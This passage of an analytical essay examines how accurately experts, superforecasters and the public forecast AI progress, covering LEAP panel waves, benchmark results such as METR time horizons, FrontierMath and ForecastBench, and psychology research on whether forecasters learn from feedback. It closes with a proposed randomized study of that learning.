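Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and who expects 90% of panelists to recognize it if it happens and 20% to see it wrongly if it doesn't, should answer 36%. Someone who answers 23% and expects shares of 90% and 10% must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 16%. The answer equals the person's own probability only in special cases, such as when the person expects the panel to agree unanimously on the right answer.

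Few panelists probably did this algebra. The question is more than three pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. So some answers may be probabilities and others shares, and nobody can now tell which are which.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It said the error did not affect the paper's main findings. It also defended asking about the panel's answers, because that question can eventually be resolved, while a direct question about "rapid" progress would leave people arguing about which scenario had occurred. titotal accepted much of this but thought the institute should have asked both questions, since readers mostly want to know what experts themselves believe.

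A commenter on titotal's post objected that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, which the commenter thought very unlikely by 2030. Someone who expected less still had to choose among the three scenarios, so a high figure for "slow" may include people who expect almost no progress.

### An early miss on programming problems

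The fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Later results can only raise the best score, so the 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that experts were substantially underestimating progress.

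That is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test set contained only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that when the panelists answered, each of the top four models had solved just one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, two of which no model had solved before. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they missed by three.

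With so few problems, a score is a weak measure of a model's underlying ability. If GPT-5.2 could solve 14% of problems of this kind, it would still get five or more out of 15 right about one time in 20. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best score among many models, which makes a high score by luck more likely.

But forecasters could have allowed for that luck, because they were predicting the highest published score rather than the average ability of AI systems. On a 15-problem test, the highest of many scores is usually inflated. This is a real miss, but on only one benchmark. Some panelists did much better than the median, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

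### A forecast for December that nearly came true in May

In the eighth wave, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to METR's published figures, the record had doubled in less than three weeks, and the public's forecast was already too low. The experts' forecast was only about 10% above the new record, so it could still prove far too low but not much too high, unless METR revises its estimate. The question resolves at the end of December.

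Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, which is less than three times the Mythos result. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters thus expected faster progress than experts on this question, although Todd found them more cautious than experts on the panel's questions overall.

### FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems

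In the first wave, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score at the time was 19%. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, the result that settled the AI Digest question. In about half a year, the best score had risen almost two-fifths of the way to the experts' 2030 forecast, so that forecast would be right only if progress slowed markedly. That could still happen, because scores on many benchmarks rise fastest in the middle of the scale.

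The LEAP forecast covers FrontierMath's first three tiers of difficulty and excludes Tier 4, the hardest. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a set of 43 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, had corrected the problems in June after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. The score can't settle the LEAP question because it comes from different problems in a different edition. Still, a system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would very probably score above 75% on the easier ones. If so, AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 about four years early. If the score on the easier tiers would also be above 90%, AI has also passed a level that only 23% of the experts had expected by 2030.

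The second wave included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, one of which has been solved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the survey in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 30% or less and another quarter giving at least 81%.

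OpenAI has since claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems. In October 2026, according to the technology site The Next Web, it also published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. One contains a proof of a special class of cases of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven problems. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

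The Navier–Stokes claim would count only if it solves the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute posed it, rather than a special case, and holds up when other mathematicians check it. If it does, an event that the experts gave a 20% chance of happening by 2030 will have happened four years before the deadline, which would count only slightly against their forecast.

### When AI would match superforecasters

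In the fifth wave, published in February 2026, panelists forecast when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of how well AI systems predict events. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to a summary that called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Many of those who expected an early AI win had also said it would mean little, since the test contains many data-heavy questions and, with enough systems competing, one would eventually win by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but it was quoting the institute's full report.

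Opinions about this milestone had recently varied even more. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, mention that Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. When the three wrote, in October 2025, superforecasters were still modestly ahead. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they also led on every measure in March 2026.

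Four months later the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI. In September, an Arabic version of one of Harford's newspaper columns, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gave the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. On that scale, always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

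"Indistinguishable" means only that the data did not show a difference, which can also happen when the data are noisy. A more serious problem is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024. The AI systems have been answering newer questions, so the institute must estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years ago. The institute acknowledges that its estimate grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026 but does not appear to have published the results.

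About half of the argument concerns questions taken from prediction markets, on which Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. Forecasters see the current market price when they answer these questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site had scored worse than the price they were shown. None had reliably beaten it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A forecaster who copied the price would therefore rank near the top, so a good score on these questions may come more from staying close to the price than from insight.

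Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. The table shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
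| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference is so small that luck could easily have produced it (p = 0.935). The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places on a combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

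A second Metaculus competition had the opposite result. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. With hundreds of people and systems competing, a single win owes something to luck, but three of the top five places are harder to attribute to luck alone.

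These results disagree about who is slightly ahead, but all of them suggest that the gap is small and that it was large on Metaculus as recently as the middle of 2025. Some skeptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew in August 2026 the view he had held a year earlier, that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with a company that builds such systems. The panel is forecasting when AI will beat the superforecasters, and in September the best system was still a tenth of a point behind them. If a system passes them within the next year, all three groups' median dates will have been too late, with the superforecasters' date the closest.

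### The latest waves and the missing scores

In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because the models had already been released. Forecasters who expected governments to intervene soon were right, but the question has not yet resolved in their favor.

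The tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, appears to be the latest the institute has published. Many of its questions are conditional. For example, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored, and someone will first have to decide which scenario that was.

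The institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report for the panel, although some first-wave questions had deadlines at the end of 2025. The verdict for LEAP is "no measurable change", because the early misses on programming problems and time horizons came from different questions in different waves, and the one question the panel has repeated will never resolve.

Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating earlier questions regularly in the panel's second year, which began in June 2026, and to show participants how accurate they had been. Several forecasts resolve at the end of December, including those for LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon. If the institute then asks the same people about the end of 2027, it could compare the errors in each person's two forecasts by early 2028.

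## Whether forecasters learned or conditions changed

If LEAP panelists' errors shrink from one round to the next, the panelists may have learned from experience, or the later round may have been easier. Psychologists' findings on when experience improves judgment help show which AI questions forecasters could learn from.

### What practice needs

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argue that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues and a chance to learn those cues. They had expected to disagree, since Klein studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders and Kahneman studied errors of judgment. But they agreed that nurses can learn to spot infections in newborn babies, because early signs exist and nurses see many sick babies. They doubted that traders can learn to pick stocks from public information, because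 any reliable cue would already have changed the price.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players don't know the next card, but good bets pay off often enough for players to learn to recognize them. Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are often skilled at only part of their job. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may likewise have no special skill at predicting when AI will transform the economy.

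*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) focuses on the quality of feedback. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and the cases people learn from resemble the cases they later predict. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading. The paper's example is a New York physician in the early 20th century who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions came true because he spread the disease with his unwashed hands. A changing environment is usually wicked too, though people can still learn if the change follows a pattern, as the seasons do.

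Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick, intuitive judgments, whereas AI forecasters often calculate. But forecasters who calculate also need some regularity to project forward, and feedback to learn which calculations work.

### What training achieved in geopolitics

In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, political experts made long-term forecasts that were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) offers another possible reason: the experts had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and no prompt feedback.

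Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues later tested training and teamwork in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two seasons, from 2011 to 2013. Participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and participants could see their own Brier scores.

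The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training in probability told people to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to guard against overconfidence. After the first season, the researchers put the 60 best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. The table shows average Brier scores in the second season by when people made their forecasts. (Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are halved to match the scale in earlier sections.)

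| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Individuals with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams without training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training improved individuals' scores by about 8% or 9%. Waiting helped much more, since untrained individuals scored 43% better in the last week than in the first. This suggests how much the different scoring dates could have affected the Metaculus analyses.

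The superforecasters' result is harder to interpret. They did not fall back toward the average in the second season, as they would have if they had merely been lucky in the first. But the researchers did not randomly leave some top performers outside the elite teams, so they could not separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of selection. Superforecasters also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

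*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants, found that differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over time. This consistency is good evidence of skill, but someone who does equally well in two rounds has not necessarily learned anything between them.

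Moore and colleagues extended the analysis to three seasons, with 2,860 forecasters and 344 questions. Forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3%, but by only 1% among people who were trained and worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year.

Practice alone seems to have helped less than training. In later seasons, returning participants were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one for training, because participants chose whether to return. People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, but perhaps only because diligent people both revise more and think harder.

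An improvement as large as the one training produced would be nearly impossible to detect in most AI forecasting programs. A 10% improvement would lower the Metaculus community's Brier score from 0.207 to 0.186. If every question had a true probability of 80%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score on a single question would have a standard deviation of 0.24. Each round would then need more than 1,000 independent questions for a fall of 0.021 to equal twice the standard error of the difference between two rounds. The geopolitical researchers needed far fewer because trained and untrained participants chose from the same list of questions, so hard questions affected both groups.

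### Which AI questions forecasters can learn from

One-year benchmark questions give forecasters the best chance to learn, because the results arrive within months and forecasters can compare them directly with their own numbers. But there are few such questions. The AI Digest survey's first round has produced ten results, while the geopolitical tournament closed 85 questions in its first season and 114 in its second.

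Forecasters who predict when AGI will arrive get no feedback until it does. In the meantime, they can see one another revise their dates, but those revisions show only how opinions have changed.

Date questions can mislead forecasters even after some of the questions resolve. Hogarth and colleagues describe a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and never learns how the others would have performed. Resolved date questions are also a filtered sample. Someone who learned only from the seven resolved date questions in Metaculus's 2021 sample would have concluded that the crowd was too cautious.

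The pace of AI progress may also change between rounds, so forecasters who underestimated last year's progress can learn last year's rate and still be wrong about this year's. Knowing how the pace tends to change helps only somewhat. Scores on new benchmarks usually rise rapidly, but Eli Lifland underestimated this rise in the Hypermind contest, and some AI Digest respondents later overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified.

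Forecasters get even poorer feedback about AI's effects on the wider world. Epoch AI suggests that the AI Digest respondents did worse on questions about these effects than on benchmark questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

### Different people

Forecast errors can shrink between rounds without any forecaster learning. The simplest reason is that different people took part. For example, Metaculus users forecast MATH and MMLU scores more accurately than the Hypermind crowd had a year earlier.

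A change of participants can also hide learning. Scores fell between Metaculus's two AI tournaments, for example, but anyone who took part in both may still have improved.

Only comparing the same people's answers across rounds can rule this out. So far, LEAP has such answers for only one question, which will never resolve. AI Digest could make the comparison across its two surveys if enough people answered both.

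### Less room for error near 100%

As with the last MATH forecasts, errors measured in points tend to shrink as scores approach 100%. One way to correct for this is to convert each score p, in percent, to log odds:

L(p) = ln(p / (100 − p))

On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is almost as large as the step from 50% to 68%. The error is L(result) − L(forecast). The table shows this error for some of the forecasts from earlier sections.

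| Forecast | Median | Result | Error in points | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| Hypermind, MATH in June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| Hypermind, MMLU in June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Hypermind, MMLU in June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | +0.88 |
| Metaculus, MATH in June 2025 | 88% | At least 94.8% | At least +6.8 | At least +0.91 |

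Hypermind's error on MMLU grew by a third in percentage points but doubled in log odds. The Metaculus error is smaller than either MMLU error in percentage points but larger than both in log odds. However, the improvement on MATH from 2022 to 2023 is large on both scales, so the 100% limit on scores doesn't explain it.

The limit can also make forecasters seem to have overcorrected. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the record was 55% when the survey opened. Since a record can't fall, their forecast could be 33 points too high but only 12 points too low. Some respondents apparently ignored such limits and forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the maximum possible.

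Revenue and time horizons have no such ceiling, which may be one reason why AI Digest respondents did worse on revenue than on benchmarks.

### Better starting figures

Wrong starting figures accounted for part of several errors in the AI Digest survey. To separate that part from the rest, let b be the record that forecasters were shown, b* the true record at that time, m their median forecast and y the result. Then

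y − m = (b* − b) + [(y − b*) − (m − b)]

The first part of the sum is the error in the starting figure, and the part in square brackets is the error in the expected progress.

For example, respondents who forecast FrontierMath after the o3 announcement had a median of about 50%. With OpenAI's 24% as the starting figure and Epoch AI's 18.7% as the true one, the formula gives

40.7 − 50 = (18.7 − 24) + [22 − 26] = −5.3 − 4

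More than half of the overestimate came from the starting figure. If organizers supply a more accurate one in the next round, errors will probably shrink even if respondents are no better at judging progress.

News can have the same effect within a single round. If the organizers had asked everyone about FrontierMath both before and after the o3 announcement, the typical error would probably have fallen from about 30 points to about 10. Someone might have attributed that drop to learning, although no forecaster had yet received a score.

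Better data make forecasts more useful whether or not the forecasters have learned anything. But forecasters who improve only because they have a recent record will do badly again when the next record is out of date.

### One release, several results

One new model can raise the record on several benchmarks at once, as GPT-4 did on MATH and MMLU in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months before the deadline. If it had waited until July, both records would probably have been lower, and Hypermind's forecasts would have looked better even though its forecasters had done nothing differently.

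Related results also contain less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose that the errors on n questions are equally variable and that every pair has a correlation of r. The average error is then only as informative as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With five benchmarks and an invented correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.7. If the errors are bell-shaped, the chance that all five results land above sound medians rises from one in 32 to one in six.

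The correlation between forecast errors is unknown. Epoch AI found that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate fairly closely with their scores on the AI Digest survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five measure one general capability. Forecast errors on these benchmarks are therefore likely to be correlated too, but the finding doesn't show how strongly. Adding more benchmarks to a round will not help much if the same few models determine the results on all of them. Organizers would learn more by adding rounds, or questions on subjects that depend less on the latest model, such as chip prices or robotics.

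### How fast the time horizon doubles

Trend extrapolation is the natural check on all four explanations, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it. But an extrapolation depends on which trend one continues. On April 20, 2026, when LEAP's eighth wave opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. There were about 8.4 months left in the year. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will reach

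1.5 × 2^(8.4 / d) hours

by the end of December. A doubling time of seven months gives 3.4 hours, and four months gives 6.4 hours.

The panel's median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which matches the slower trend, but this doesn't prove that experts extrapolated it. Some may have expected fast progress but doubted that METR would measure every new model in time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements can come some time after a model's release and that it may skip some models. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach 3.4 hours in mid-September. An expert who expected that pace, but also expected the published record to lag by three and a half months, would have given the same answer. The median could also be the midpoint between people who expected very fast progress and people who expected almost none.

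Estimates of the doubling time have changed. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's older estimate as seven months. METR had noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points. Results from a new version of its tasks then supported the faster rate. The tenfold yearly growth in the post's title implies a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would take the 80% horizon from 1.5 hours to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, so a forecaster could know about the faster trend and still reasonably choose a lower number.

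It's also unclear whether these rates suit the 80% horizon. The seven-month figure describes the 50% horizon, and using it for the 80% horizon assumes that the two grow in proportion. That assumption will be wrong if models become more reliable on tasks they could already sometimes do. For example, if the 50% horizon doubled every seven months but fell from eight times the 80% horizon to six times over the rest of the year, the 80% horizon would end the year at 4.6 hours instead of 3.4. The four-month rate is more directly connected to the 80% horizon, because Daniel Kokotajlo used it for that horizon in his April 2026 forecasts.

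Choices in the analysis also affect measured progress. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or more than two months of progress if horizons double every seven months. METR says the results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as models solve more of its tasks.

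The starting date made as much difference as the doubling time. Extrapolating from the Mythos result of about 3.1 hours, which METR reported while the survey was still open, gives much higher figures for the end of 2026:

| Starting point | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on April 20 | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours on May 8 | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |

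Projecting a slow trend from the May result gives a slightly higher figure than projecting a fast trend from the April result. If LEAP had asked its question three weeks later, panelists using the same method might have given answers twice as high. For a trend to be a fair baseline, researchers therefore have to choose its starting point, time period and formula before they see the results.

### A study that could isolate learning

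Researchers could separate learning from these other causes by using random assignment, the geopolitical tournament's main advantage. They would recruit one panel and ask everyone the same questions, with deadlines a few months away. When the questions resolved, a randomly chosen half would receive their scores and a short account of their errors. Everyone would then answer a second set of comparable questions, with the same background figures. The other half would receive their first-round feedback only after this second round.

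Let A be the average error, without regard to sign, of the people who received their scores promptly, and B that of the people still waiting. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the rounds. The effect of the feedback is

(B₂ − A₂) − (B₁ − A₁)

A positive number means the people who got prompt feedback improved more. New models, better data and benchmarks near 100% would affect both halves, so they could not easily produce such a difference. The researchers would still need to measure errors on a scale that accounts for the maximum possible score, and to check whether more people dropped out of one half than the other. People in the half waiting for feedback could work out their own errors from public results, so the study would measure only the added effect of formal scoring.

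If the forecasters who received feedback and those who didn't improve equally between rounds, feedback made no difference, but both groups may have learned from following the news, or the second round may have been easier. Comparing them with a trend extrapolation, using a formula fixed before the first round, would help separate these two explanations. If the formula improved just as much as the forecasters, easier questions would be the likelier explanation. If the forecasters improved relative to the formula, their judgment may have improved, though the formula could also have failed because progress changed speed. It would take several rounds to tell these possibilities apart.

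As another check, the researchers could recruit a few dozen newcomers in each round from the original list of candidates and give them the same questions and background figures. If experienced panelists did no better than the newcomers, practice on the panel would probably have added little.

LEAP is large enough for a version of this study. Mellers and colleagues had an average of 177 people in each group in their first season, and LEAP's 339 experts and 60 superforecasters would make two groups of about 200. Finding enough questions would be harder. Participants in the geopolitical tournament answered an average of 48 questions in the first season, while LEAP panelists get five or six a month, many with deadlines years away. The Forecasting Research Institute already plans to repeat questions and to show panelists their accuracy, so the main change would be to delay the scores for half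 the panelists.
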